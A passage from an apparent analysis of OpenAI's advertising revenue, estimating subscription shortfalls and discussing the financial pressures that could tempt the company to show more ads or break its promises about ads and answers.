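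In January, Martin Peers of The Information called ads "the obvious way for the company to make real money" from people who use ChatGPT without paying. He added that staying out would have left the market for chatbot ads open to Google. Sales to businesses may make up for the missing revenue, but they don't reduce the expense of serving free users.

Persuading those users to subscribe could replace only part of the money. A Go subscription brings in $96 a year at the US price of $8 a month. To replace the $77 billion missing in Mahaney's case, OpenAI would need about 800 million more Go subscribers, or 29% of the 2.75 billion weekly users it expects in 2030. It would need more still if it charged less in poorer countries. Most of the missing money would therefore probably have to come from business customers and developers.

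For the next year or two, OpenAI's finances depend much more on those customers than on ads. It could still be a very large company in 2030 with a modest ad business, but it probably couldn't fund its planned computing budget or offer each user as many free messages.

### What a missed target could encourage

A company that is behind on its ad revenue has a reason to show more ads, and OpenAI also has investors to convince. It now relies partly on continued ad growth to answer doubts about the whole company. When the *Journal* reported that total revenue had stopped growing, a spokesman replied that "our advertising business is scaling rapidly", according to Landymore.

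OpenAI could bring in money quickly by showing more ads, because it wouldn't have to develop a new product. If ads were earning $25 billion in 2030 and revenue responded to more ads as it did in Similarweb's data for May and June, doubling the number of ads would add about $10 billion a year. OpenAI didn't set a maximum number of ads in its January promises, and it can open more subjects to advertisers by changing its own rules, as it has already done.

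The promises do rule out some other ways to raise ad revenue, such as letting ads influence answers or optimizing for time spent in ChatGPT. Users would notice four ads below a reply, but probably not a slight increase in how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's hotel. The promise about time spent is also hard to check, since people may have longer conversations because ChatGPT has become more useful.

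OpenAI now has a strong financial reason to keep its promises. About 96% of its revenue comes from sources other than advertising, so it could easily lose more from subscribers who stopped trusting ChatGPT than it would gain from advertisers. That reason would weaken as ads became a larger part of the business. The temptation to break the promises would probably be greatest if ads were earning tens of billions of dollars but were still far below target, and OpenAI was running short of cash.

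A stock market listing could add to the pressure, because shareholders would see OpenAI's results every quarter. OpenAI would also have to publish audited accounts. If those reported ad revenue separately, outsiders could compare it with the number of ads they see in ChatGPT and judge whether OpenAI was earning more from each ad or just showing more of them.
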